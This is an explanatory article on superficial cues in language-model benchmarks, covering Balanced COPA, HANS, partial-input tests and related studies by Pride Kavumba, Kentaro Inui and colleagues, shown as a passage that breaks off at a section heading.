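# Superficial cues in language models: Balanced COPA and related studies by Pride Kavumba, Kentaro Inui and colleagues

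## What superficial cues are and how researchers test for them

A superficial cue is a feature of a test item that predicts the right answer but has nothing to do with the task, such as a word that happens to be more common in correct answers. In tests of language models, such cues often cause the Clever Hans problem, in which an AI system gives right answers for reasons unrelated to the task. The problem is named after a horse in Berlin who seemed, in the early 1900s, to add, read and tell the date by tapping his hoof. Between 2019 and 2023 the computer scientist Pride Kavumba published four studies of superficial cues with various co-authors. Kentaro Inui, who then headed a language-processing laboratory at Tohoku University in Japan, co-wrote three of them.

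In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he tested Hans, a horse that was supposed to be able to read and count. He held up number cards, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. When Pfungst put large blinders on him, Hans was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. He was responding to head movements. People leaned slightly forward after asking a question, which started the tapping, and involuntarily jerked their heads up a little when the count was right, which stopped it. Pfungst also noticed that Hans never looked at the words he was supposed to read or the objects he was supposed to count, so he could not have been reading or counting them, however accurate his answers. Most tests for superficial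 cues rely on the same inference.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied the name "Clever Hans" to image classifiers. One classifier they studied identified horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". The same year, Benjamin Heinzerling used the name for language models in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, an article in The Gradient (NLP is natural language processing). Heinzerling also co-wrote the first of Kavumba's four papers, whose title mentions Clever Hans. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that researchers seldom define the term formally.

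### COPA, BERT and RoBERTa

That first paper concerns COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a test of everyday causal reasoning that Melissa Roemmele and colleagues published in 2011. Each question gives a premise and asks which of two sentences is its more plausible cause or effect. For example, one question asks whether a man broke his toe because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot. Researchers train models on 500 of the 1,000 questions and test them on the other 500. Guessing scores 50%.

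Before neural networks replaced them, the leading COPA systems relied on word association. They used a large body of text to compute the pointwise mutual information between words in the premise and words in each alternative, log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], which is high when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The best of these systems reached 71.4% in 2017. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) then measured 76.5% for BERT and 87.7% for RoBERTa, two language models of about 350 million parameters each. These scores are no guide to current systems, but in 2019 they looked like a large step forward in commonsense reasoning.

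Both models had first learned from a large amount of ordinary text by predicting hidden, or "masked", words, a stage called pretraining. BERT's pretraining also included judging whether one sentence plausibly follows another. RoBERTa, an optimised variant, was pretrained without this task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of a single task. Since that task requires choosing an answer rather than predicting a missing word, researchers commonly replace the word-prediction layer with a classification head, a new output layer that has not yet been trained.

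For COPA, Kavumba and colleagues joined the premise to each alternative, with the cause always before the effect. The model converts each pair into a vector z, and the head computes a score, w·z + b. The alternative with the higher score is the model's answer. Fine-tuning adjusts w, b and the rest of the model's weights until correct alternatives tend to score higher than wrong ones.

This procedure doesn't require the score to depend on causation. If a word is more common in correct alternatives than in incorrect ones, raising the score of every alternative that contains it, regardless of the premise, will reduce the training error, so training will adjust the weights to do this.

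### Hiding part of the question

The simplest way to look for such a word is a partial-input test. Researchers hide a part of each question that a model should need to answer it, then train and test a model on the rest. Accuracy should drop to chance, and anything higher indicates that the remaining text contains cues.

Two groups made the method well known in 2018 with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, the premise that two dogs are running through a field entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the hypothesis that the pets are sitting on a couch, and is neutral towards the hypothesis that some puppies are running to catch a stick. For the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

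Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only counts of words and word pairs. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%. The workers' habits explained these results. They could quickly contradict a sentence by writing "nobody", "no" or "never", write a neutral one by adding a purpose, or write an entailed one by replacing "dog" with "animal". The word "cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs behind SNLI show dogs. The instructions to the workers may have introduced some of the cues, since the example with the two dogs comes from those instructions, and "outdoors" and "animal" were both among the words most typical of entailment.

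Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten NLI datasets. The network beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on six of them, with 69% accuracy on SNLI, and matched it on the other four. It gained most on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. Poliak and colleagues cautioned that a model might do well on hypotheses alone not only because it has learned accidental patterns in the dataset, but also because it has learned facts about the world, which is arguably part of understanding language.

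A high score on partial input proves that cues exist, but not that a model given the whole question relies on them. To test for this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. They then tested NLI models that saw the whole question on both sets. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on easy questions and 72.7% on hard ones. Reliance on cues would produce such a gap, though the hard questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues. The model must also have used something besides the classifier's cues, because it scored far above chance on the hard questions, where those cues always pointed to the wrong label.

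Hard questions may also contain cues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a new cue for those labels. They thought balancing the cues across the labels was better than deleting them.

Heinzerling proposed in his essay that researchers routinely check new datasets by hiding input, shuffling the word order, assigning some labels at random, and replacing nouns and verbs with arbitrary ones. If a model's score barely changes, the dataset is probably not measuring what its makers intended.

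### Neutralising the cue

Heinzerling was writing about a result from earlier in 2019. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two assumptions connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two assumptions are that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task, but Niven and Kao did not believe that this score reflected an understanding of the arguments.

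They began by counting words, with three measures that Kavumba and colleagues later took over for COPA:

- A word's applicability is the number of questions in which it occurs in one option but not in the other.
- Its productivity is the share of those questions in which the option containing the word is correct. With two options, anything above 50% is useful to a model.
- Its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of questions.

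The strongest single cue was "not". The rule of choosing the assumption that contained "not" applied to 64% of the items (its coverage) and gave the right answer for 61% of those (its productivity). In the test set alone, its productivity was only 52%, so "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker signals in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are".

Niven and Kao then tested BERT on partial inputs. Given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, BERT reached 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised this by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the full 77%. That sum is shaky because it uses the best of 20 runs in each condition. The median was 67.5% for the assumptions alone, but it fell to 57% with the reason added and 50% with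 the claim added.

Their last experiment is much stronger evidence. The test's design lets them mirror every item by negating its claim. When the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, for example, the assumption that was wrong becomes the right one. With the original and mirrored items together, each assumption is right once and wrong once, so the word "not" no longer helps predict the answer. BERT, trained on the original items and tested on this combined set, averaged 50%, with a best run of 53%.

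When Niven and Kao put mirrored items into the training data too, BERT did score above chance, according to a footnote in their paper. They attributed this to other regularities in how claims and assumptions combine, and left the details to a later paper. So the fall to 50% shows that BERT had relied on cues when the training data contained them, but not whether it could have learned the task from data without those cues. Kavumba and colleagues took up that question for COPA with a mirrored training set, Balanced COPA.

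Counting words and hiding premises both miss cues that consist in a relation between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied one of these in NLI, word overlap. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words, and only 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test, HANS, in which every hypothesis reuses words of the premise but only half of the pairs are entailments. It has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates, and covers three versions of the rule:

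| Rule a model might follow | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of the premise's words is entailed | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Any unbroken string of words from the premise is entailed | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise is entailed | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

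Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the true entailments in HANS. On the non-entailments they mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped. Crowd workers also made errors on HANS, but they scored about the same on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the overlap rule did not cause their errors.

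McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS to the training data, about 8% of its size. Most of the models now did very well, which suggests that the original failure came largely from the data and less from an inability of BERT to represent who did what to whom. However, when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled some of those types correctly but scored 0% on others.

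### The four papers and their authors

Kavumba's studies start from these results and ask how far they extend, and whether a different way of training would help.

- 2019: Kavumba, Inoue, Heinzerling, Singh, Reisert and Inui asked whether BERT and RoBERTa owed their COPA scores to word cues.
- 2021: Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, asked whether meta-learning, a form of training in two nested loops, would help models on questions without cues. The colleagues were Ana Brassard and Inui.
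- 2022: Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, asked whether models fine-tuned on a few fill-in-the-blank examples use cues too.
- 2023: Kavumba, Inui and colleagues asked whether training a model to write out a reason for its answer makes it depend less on cues.

Inui is an author of the 2019, 2021 and 2023 papers, but not of *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*. Kavumba wrote that paper with Ryo Takahashi and Yusuke Oda. Kavumba was then at Tohoku University and the research institute RIKEN AIP, and his co-authors were at LegalForce Research. Oda also had a post at Tohoku.

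Inui is now Professor of Natural Language Processing at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, according to MBZUAI's *Kentaro Inui*. He also runs a team at RIKEN AIP, and his research has moved towards the inner workings of models. Inui (2026) wrote on the team's poster, *Natural Language Understanding Team*, that a mechanistic understanding of generative AI is "needed to ensure safety, fairness, and trustworthiness".

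## Balanced COPA (2019): word cues in a test of causal reasoning

Kavumba and colleagues started with the 500 COPA questions that researchers use for training, and counted how often each word appeared in correct and in wrong alternatives. For any word, let c be the number of questions in which only the correct alternative contains it, and w the number in which only the wrong one does. With n questions in total, Niven and Kao's three measures are:

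- applicability = c + w
- productivity = c / (c + w)
- coverage = (c + w) / n

The word with the highest coverage was "a". Its applicability was 106, so its coverage was 106/500, or 21.2%. Its productivity was 57.5%, which works out at 61 correct alternatives against 45 wrong ones. The five words with the highest coverage were:

| Word | Only in the correct alternative | Only in the wrong alternative | Productivity | Coverage |
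|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 61 | 45 | 57.5% | 21.2% |
| the | 33 | 52 | 38.8% | 17.0% |
| to | 33 | 49 | 40.2% | 16.4% |
| was | 34 | 21 | 61.8% | 11.0% |
| in | 26 | 21 | 55.3% | 9.4% |

These imbalances are small and could be due to chance. A model that always chose the alternative with "a", and guessed when the word didn't help, would score 51.6% on these questions. If "a" had no connection with correctness, a split at least as uneven as 61 to 45 would still turn up about one time in seven. Of the five words, "the" has the split least likely to arise by chance, and even that would turn up about one time in twenty.

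A partial-input test gave much stronger evidence. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, without the premises, and its accuracy averaged 59.6% over three runs. On 500 test questions, guessing would rarely score more than four or five points above or below 50%. An accidental imbalance in the training questions would not have helped on the test questions, so the model must have learned a pattern that holds in both halves of COPA.

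Kavumba and colleagues attributed the result to unevenly distributed words, but the experiment can't separate the effect of these words from that of other properties of the alternatives. For example, some events are more likely than others whatever the premise, and RoBERTa may have learned that too.

### Mirrored questions

To make such cues useless, Kavumba and colleagues wrote a second version of every training question, with the same alternatives but a new premise that makes the originally wrong one correct. In one original question, the premise is that the stain came out of the shirt, and the correct cause is "I bleached the shirt" rather than "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored question, the premise is that the shirt did not have a hole anymore, so "I patched the shirt" is correct.

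Balanced COPA combines the 500 original questions with the 500 mirrored ones, so every alternative is correct once and wrong once. The word "a" now appears only in the correct alternative in 61 + 45 questions and only in the wrong one in 45 + 61, so its productivity is exactly 50%. The same holds for any other property of the alternatives, including their length and how likely the events are in general. A model that sees only the alternatives can't get more than half of Balanced COPA right.

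Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote the new premises. They were asked to keep each one close to the original premise in wording, length and style, and to avoid using words from the alternatives or directly associating the premise with the correct alternative.

Kavumba and colleagues then had crowd workers answer 100 original questions and 100 from Balanced COPA, with three workers per question. The majority answer was correct for 100% of the original questions and 97% of the balanced ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.973 for the original questions and 0.798 for the balanced ones. Kavumba and colleagues considered the two sets comparable in difficulty, though they found some mirrored questions "a bit tricky at first glance". For one of these, the original premise is "I received a package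 in the mail", and the correct effect is that the package triggered my curiosity. The mirrored premise changes "a package" to "someone's package", which makes taking it to the post office the better answer, and a reader who misses the change will get it wrong.

Only the training half of COPA has mirrored questions. Kavumba and colleagues tested every model on the original 500 test questions, which still contain cues.

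### BERT and RoBERTa on easy and hard questions

They therefore divided the test questions into 190 easy ones, which the model that saw only the alternatives got right in all three runs, and 310 hard ones. The hard questions do not seem to be free of superficial cues, although Kavumba and colleagues describe them that way. The model's average accuracy of 59.6% is 298 correct answers out of 500 per run. Since 190 of these were the easy questions, it got only about 108 of the 310 hard ones right, or 35%. On most hard questions, then, whatever the model had learned from the alternatives led to the wrong answer. A model that relies on the same cues should do better on the easy questions and worse on the hard ones.

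The table gives average accuracy over three runs. The rows marked "half" are for models trained on only 500 of the 1,000 balanced questions.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original (500) | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced, half (500) | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | Balanced (1,000) | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original (500) | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
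| RoBERTa | Balanced, half (500) | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced (1,000) | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT scored 12 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones after ordinary training, and the gap nearly disappeared after balanced training. Its overall score hardly fell, because it lost accuracy on the easy questions but gained some on the hard ones. Kavumba and colleagues concluded that BERT uses cues when they are available but can learn the task "to a certain degree" without them.

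The rows for 500 balanced questions help separate the effect of balance from the effect of doubling the data. Balance alone cut BERT's gap from 12 points to 4, and RoBERTa's from 6.3 to 2. But it improved accuracy on the hard questions by only 0.9 and 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. So balanced data reduced the reliance on cues, but most of the improvement on hard questions came with the other 500 questions.

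The paper is inconsistent about RoBERTa. In the abstract, Kavumba and colleagues write that RoBERTa "does not appear to rely on superficial cues". In the body, they report a statistically significant gap between its scores on the easy and hard questions, and write that this "still suggests some reliance on superficial cues". The dataset's website, *Balanced COPA*, repeats both statements.

The paper's body is closer to the evidence, though a 6.3-point gap isn't conclusive by itself. The best of the older word-association systems had the same gap, 75.3% against 69.0%, and it couldn't have learned cues from COPA questions because it had never trained on them. Some of the easy questions may therefore be easier for reasons other than cues. Cues are still the more likely explanation for RoBERTa, because its gap disappeared after balanced training.

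In one of two further analyses, Kavumba and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained only a linear classifier on the models' output. With the original training questions, BERT still reached 71.7% accuracy and RoBERTa 76.4%, so pretraining had already given them much of what they needed to tell plausible sentence pairs from implausible ones. Even this small classifier picked up cues, since frozen BERT scored 80.5% on easy questions and 66.3% on hard ones.

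The other analysis measured how strongly a model's score responds to a small change in the vector that represents each word. Balanced training made BERT less sensitive to a few words with high productivity, such as "went" and "mother". The effect on less productive words was unclear, and RoBERTa showed no trend, so this analysis adds little to the accuracy results.

BERT's recovery seems to conflict with Niven and Kao's finding that its accuracy fell to chance once the cues no longer worked. Kavumba and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that COPA is an easier task, which word association can largely solve, whereas comprehending arguments takes world knowledge and complex reasoning. The second is that Niven and Kao mirrored their items by negating them, and other research had found that BERT often ignores negation.

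The test sets differed too. Niven and Kao tested BERT on original and mirrored items together, but Kavumba and colleagues tested it only on original questions, so their result does not show whether BERT could answer both versions of a question correctly.

### Similarity between premise and answer

In 2021, two researchers at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics objected that if word association can largely solve COPA, a model trained on Balanced COPA may have learned association rather than causation. Mirroring removes cues within the alternatives, but the correct alternative can still resemble the premise more than the wrong one does. In the shirt example, bleach goes with stains and patches go with holes, so matching topics gives the right answer both times. The researchers found that a ready-made sentence-similarity model scored 66.8% on COPA, almost as high as the 69.5% they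 measured for fine-tuned BERT.

COPA's makers had tried to prevent this. Roemmele and Gordon (2024) explain in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* that the wrong alternative is supposed to have some connection with the premise, but not a clear causal one, and that such alternatives are particularly hard to write.

To test for reliance on similarity, the Shanghai researchers added the premise as a third alternative. It is as similar to the premise as a sentence can be, but it is always wrong because an event can't be its own cause or effect. For comparison, they also tried adding a random sentence from the test set instead. BERT scored 59.3% with the random sentence and 11.6% with the premise. RoBERTa fell from 83.3% to 66.7%. With balanced training, it fell slightly more, from 85.6% to 65.7%. This test may exaggerate the problem, because a repeated premise is an odd answer and the models had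 seen nothing like it in training.

Their second test, BCOPA-CE, is more natural. For each of the 500 premises in COPA's test set, they paired one plausible cause with one plausible effect and asked for each in turn. For the premise "The accident was my fault", the cause is that I was absent-minded and the effect is that I felt guilty. Both alternatives fit the topic, so a model has to use the question to choose between them. The test has 1,000 questions and is balanced, since every alternative is correct once and wrong once.

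They also proposed a remedy, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

L = (1 − λ) · L_CE + λ · (z₀ − z₁)²

Here L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and z₀ and z₁ are the scores of the two alternatives when cause and effect are swapped in the input. The extra term penalises a model for preferring either alternative after the swap, because neither should be a good answer to the opposite question. They set λ to 0.01.

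| Model | Training | COPA test | Hard questions | BCOPA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 69.5% | 61.6% | 51.5% |
| BERT | Balanced COPA | 70.0% | 69.7% | 51.1% |
| BERT | Original, with the extra term | 71.1% | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 86.3% | 83.1% | 73.0% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA | 87.3% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| RoBERTa | Original, with the extra term | 87.7% | 84.5% | 83.9% |

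BERT could barely distinguish causes from effects, with or without balanced training. RoBERTa could to some extent, but balanced training made it slightly worse. Two newer models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, also got worse, by 9.1 and 2.5 points respectively. The researchers suspected that training on each pair of alternatives twice had strengthened the models' tendency to match topics.

Their results also support part of the 2019 paper. Balanced training improved accuracy on the hard questions for all four models, and for three of them it helped more than the extra term did. Balanced COPA discourages models from relying on cues in the alternatives, while the extra term discourages them from ignoring the direction of causation.

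Balanced COPA illustrates a more general limit of partial-input tests. A score at chance on partial input doesn't prove that a dataset has no cues, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) had pointed out a few months earlier in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They demonstrated this with a version of SNLI that contains every hypothesis three times, once with each label, and replaces each premise with the name of the label. A model that sees only the hypotheses can't beat chance on this dataset, but one that also sees the premises can get a perfect score without understanding a single sentence.

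They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the questions it had previously failed. For example, the word "camera" was enough for it to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in SNLI's photographs tend to smile at cameras.

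### COPA since 2019

In 2022, Kavumba, Heinzerling, Inui and Ana Brassard published COPA-SSE, a set of partly structured explanations for COPA questions. *CommonWhy* (2026), a dataset for causal commonsense reasoning, cites it.

COPA is now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. In 2019 the best system in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes COPA, scored almost 85% on COPA. Roemmele and Gordon, two of COPA's original authors, measured 97.6% in 2024 for Llama 2 70B, an openly available model given only four example questions in its prompt. They wrote that COPA "will soon become outdated". Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured 99.1% for Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024.

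Cues in the alternatives can't explain such scores. A model trained to find them got about 60% from them, and a model that scores 99% must also get nearly all the hard questions right. Memorisation is harder to exclude, because COPA's test questions and answers are online. Chi and colleagues compared COPA with new causal questions based on news articles from 2024, which the models could not have seen in training. Claude 3 Opus scored 75.8% on the easier set of new questions and 69.2% on the harder one. They concluded that language models mostly recall causal knowledge and can't yet reason about causes as people do. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the new questions may also be harder, or more often faulty, for reasons unrelated to their newness. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions and their answers, and for the harder set it also generated false causal claims to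 mislead the models.

COPA's sentences still have other uses. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) split 105 test questions about effects into 210 pairs, each with a premise and one possible effect. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each effect was from 0 to 100, and eight recent models each rated it 30 times. The models agreed with people about effects that were very likely or very unlikely. But they seldom gave ratings in the middle of the scale, and their answers varied much less than people's did. These differences can't show up in a test where the only task is to choose the more plausible alternative.

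### Large models that answer without the question

Researchers have repeated the partial-input test on much larger models, usually by leaving the question out of the prompt instead of training a model on the answers alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer choices from three popular tests with four choices per question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

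The researchers tested for memorisation by showing the models the question with blank or identical choices, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. The models beat the baseline only once, and only narrowly. The researchers then asked Llama 2 to guess the missing question before answering it. On a school science test, there were 43 cases where it chose the correct answer and its guess made sense with the choices. The guess matched the meaning of the real question in 42% of those cases.

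So a model can answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring it from the choices, which hardly counts as using a superficial cue. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied this in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, using models that write out their reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% on the science test from the choices alone. Some of the models' reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When they guessed the question and answered correctly, their guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this difference is hard to explain if the guesses didn't affect the answers.

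This defence doesn't apply to Balanced COPA, where the alternatives fit two different premises equally well and no strategy can recover the right one.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) are more critical of multiple-choice tests in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on answer choices alone, much as Kavumba and colleagues had with RoBERTa. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag whose makers had tried to remove such shortcuts. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten choices per question, it scored 41%, compared with 23% when they prompted it without training. They recommend dropping the choices and having a second model check whether a free-form answer matches the correct one.

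The two groups are partly measuring different things. Training a model on the choices shows how much information they contain, while prompting a model shows how it uses them without that training. Neither method shows whether a model uses shortcuts when it can see the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, addressed that with a design close to Balanced COPA's, but for testing instead of training. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions that could share the same two answer choices, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but had different correct answers. They found 820 questions on which a model that ignores the question can't beat chance. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original questions. Shortcuts therefore don't explain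 why some models rank above others, though all the models could still gain from them about equally.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tries to count only the harmful cases. It flags a question if models can answer it from the choices alone but guess the missing question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. On Social IQa, which concerns everyday social situations, 23% of the questions still had shortcuts. Removing the flagged questions did not change the ranking of ten models across all 12 tests, which did not include COPA.

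## Are Prompt-based Models Clueless? (2022): cues in models trained with prompts

In the 2019 study, BERT and RoBERTa learned COPA through a new classification head. By 2022, researchers could instead use prompt-based fine-tuning, which needs far fewer examples. They rewrite each question as a text with a blank, and the model fills the blank using its word-prediction layer from pretraining.

For NLI, Kavumba and colleagues used the template "premise? ___, hypothesis", so an input might read "Two dogs are running through a field? ___, there are animals outdoors." The blank can be filled with "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral or "no" for contradiction, and the model's answer is the word to which it assigns the highest probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct word more probable, whereas ordinary chatbot prompting does not change the weights.

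For COPA, the template lists both alternatives, and the model fills in the blank with one of them, as in "___, because I tipped the bottle." For questions about causes, the paper's appendix gives the template "premise, so ___", where the blank would be an effect. This may only be a misprint.

There were two reasons to hope that prompting would prevent models from learning cues. It adds no random weights, and a prompt-based model can learn from a few dozen examples. A classification head starts with random weights and needs many examples to become useful, and each additional example gives the model another chance to learn patterns specific to one dataset.

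Kavumba and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large. They trained it on 16 examples per label for NLI, 48 in all, and on 8 to 100 examples for COPA. They ran every experiment three times with different random seeds.

They also distinguished two kinds of cue. A contextless cue, such as the word "not", is visible in the hypothesis or answer alone. A context cue, such as word overlap, is visible only when a model compares the hypothesis or answer with the premise. A model may use one kind and not the other, so they tested for both.

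### Word overlap

Kavumba and colleagues used HANS to test for context cues in NLI. In HANS, the hypothesis always reuses the premise's words but follows from it only half the time. After training on MultiNLI, the models got 98.7% of the entailed pairs right but only 7.4% of the non-entailed pairs. After training on SNLI, they got 91.3% and 31.7% right, respectively.

The models were wrong on 93% of the pairs that are not entailed, too often for guessing, which would be wrong about 50% of the time. They must have been following a rule that consistently gives the wrong answer on these pairs. The rule can't have been to answer "yes" to everything, because the models trained on MultiNLI got 66.7% of ordinary MultiNLI questions right, and giving the same answer every time would score only about 35%. Something about the HANS pairs must therefore have led them to say "yes", and the shared words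 are the most likely cause.

Kavumba and colleagues then shuffled the words within each sentence of HANS and tested the same models again. They expected accuracy to fall to chance if the models were sensitive to meaning.

| Training data | Rule that HANS tests | Entailed | Entailed, shuffled | Not entailed | Not entailed, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Same words | 99.0% | 92.3% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
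| MultiNLI | Unbroken string of words | 99.6% | 89.5% | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| MultiNLI | Complete clause or phrase | 97.4% | 89.9% | 8.9% | 12.4% |
| SNLI | Same words | 87.8% | 80.7% | 57.0% | 16.7% |
| SNLI | Unbroken string of words | 90.9% | 85.2% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| SNLI | Complete clause or phrase | 95.3% | 75.8% | 17.6% | 25.8% |

They concluded that the models hardly rely on meaning. For the models trained on MultiNLI, this adds little to the first result, since they already answered "yes" to nearly every pair and had little room to change their answers. One of the SNLI results also contradicts the conclusion. On pairs that merely share words, shuffling reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 16.7%, so word order had been helping these models reject false entailments. But the 57.0% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points across the three runs.

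Kavumba and colleagues also looked at attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. They compared two premises, "The president was advised by the doctor" and "The president advised the doctor", each followed by the hypothesis that the doctor advised the president. The model answered "yes" both times, and its attention maps barely differed, though two sentence pairs are weak evidence. They acknowledged that other researchers doubt whether attention weights can explain a model's behaviour, and used them only alongside their other results.

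### COPA and the problem of sorting questions by a model's failures

Kavumba and colleagues reused the easy and hard COPA questions from 2019 for contextless cues, but needed a new split for context cues. They shuffled the words of each alternative and left the premise intact, so "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still chose the correct alternative 78% of the time. They put the questions that most of the models had solved into a subset "with cues" and the rest into one "without cues".

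The table gives the accuracy of prompt-based RoBERTa on ordinary, unshuffled questions from each subset.

| Training examples | With contextless cues | Without contextless cues | With context cues | Without context cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| 16 | 77.0% | 77.4% | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 82.4% | 53.5% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 53.8% |
| 96 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 87.0% | 57.9% |
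| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% | 87.9% | 54.2% |

With up to 32 training examples, the models showed no sign of relying on contextless cues. Kavumba and colleagues found this encouraging, since 32 is a typical number for this kind of training. They thought reliance grew with more examples, but the 4.6-point gap at 100 examples is weak evidence, since it could easily be due to chance with only 190 questions in one subset and 310 in the other.

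The gap for context cues is much larger, 33.7 points at 100 examples, and Kavumba and colleagues concluded that the models exploit these cues. This inference has several problems.

First, they equated the 78% accuracy with the share of questions that contain context cues. But a model that guesses gets half the questions right. If it recognises the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 78% therefore corresponds to a k of only 56%.

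More importantly, the model may have recognised something that wasn't superficial. Shuffled alternatives keep all their content words. Another COPA question asks for the effect of tipping a bottle, and the words "liquid", "bottle" and "poured" in any order are enough for a person to prefer that alternative to the one with "froze". Knowing that liquid pours from a tipped bottle is the kind of causal knowledge COPA was designed to test. Shuffling removes grammar, so it can show that a model doesn't need grammar to answer, but it can't show that the model uses accidental patterns.

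The last problem is how they chose the questions. Judging by the scores in the table, about 90 of the 500 test questions ended up in the subset without context cues. According to the Japanese version of the paper (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022), the models that sorted the questions were also prompt-based. Very similar models had therefore already failed these 90 questions when given the premise and every word of the alternatives. Suppose that RoBERTa used no cues but had learned less about some kinds of event than others. It would fail questions about those events when the words were shuffled and often fail them again with the words in order, which would produce the same gap.

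This objection applies less to the easy and hard questions from 2019, because the model that sorted them was never given the premises. A model's failure on a question without its premise is weaker evidence that the full question is difficult than failure with it.

### The 90.1% figure for MultiNLI

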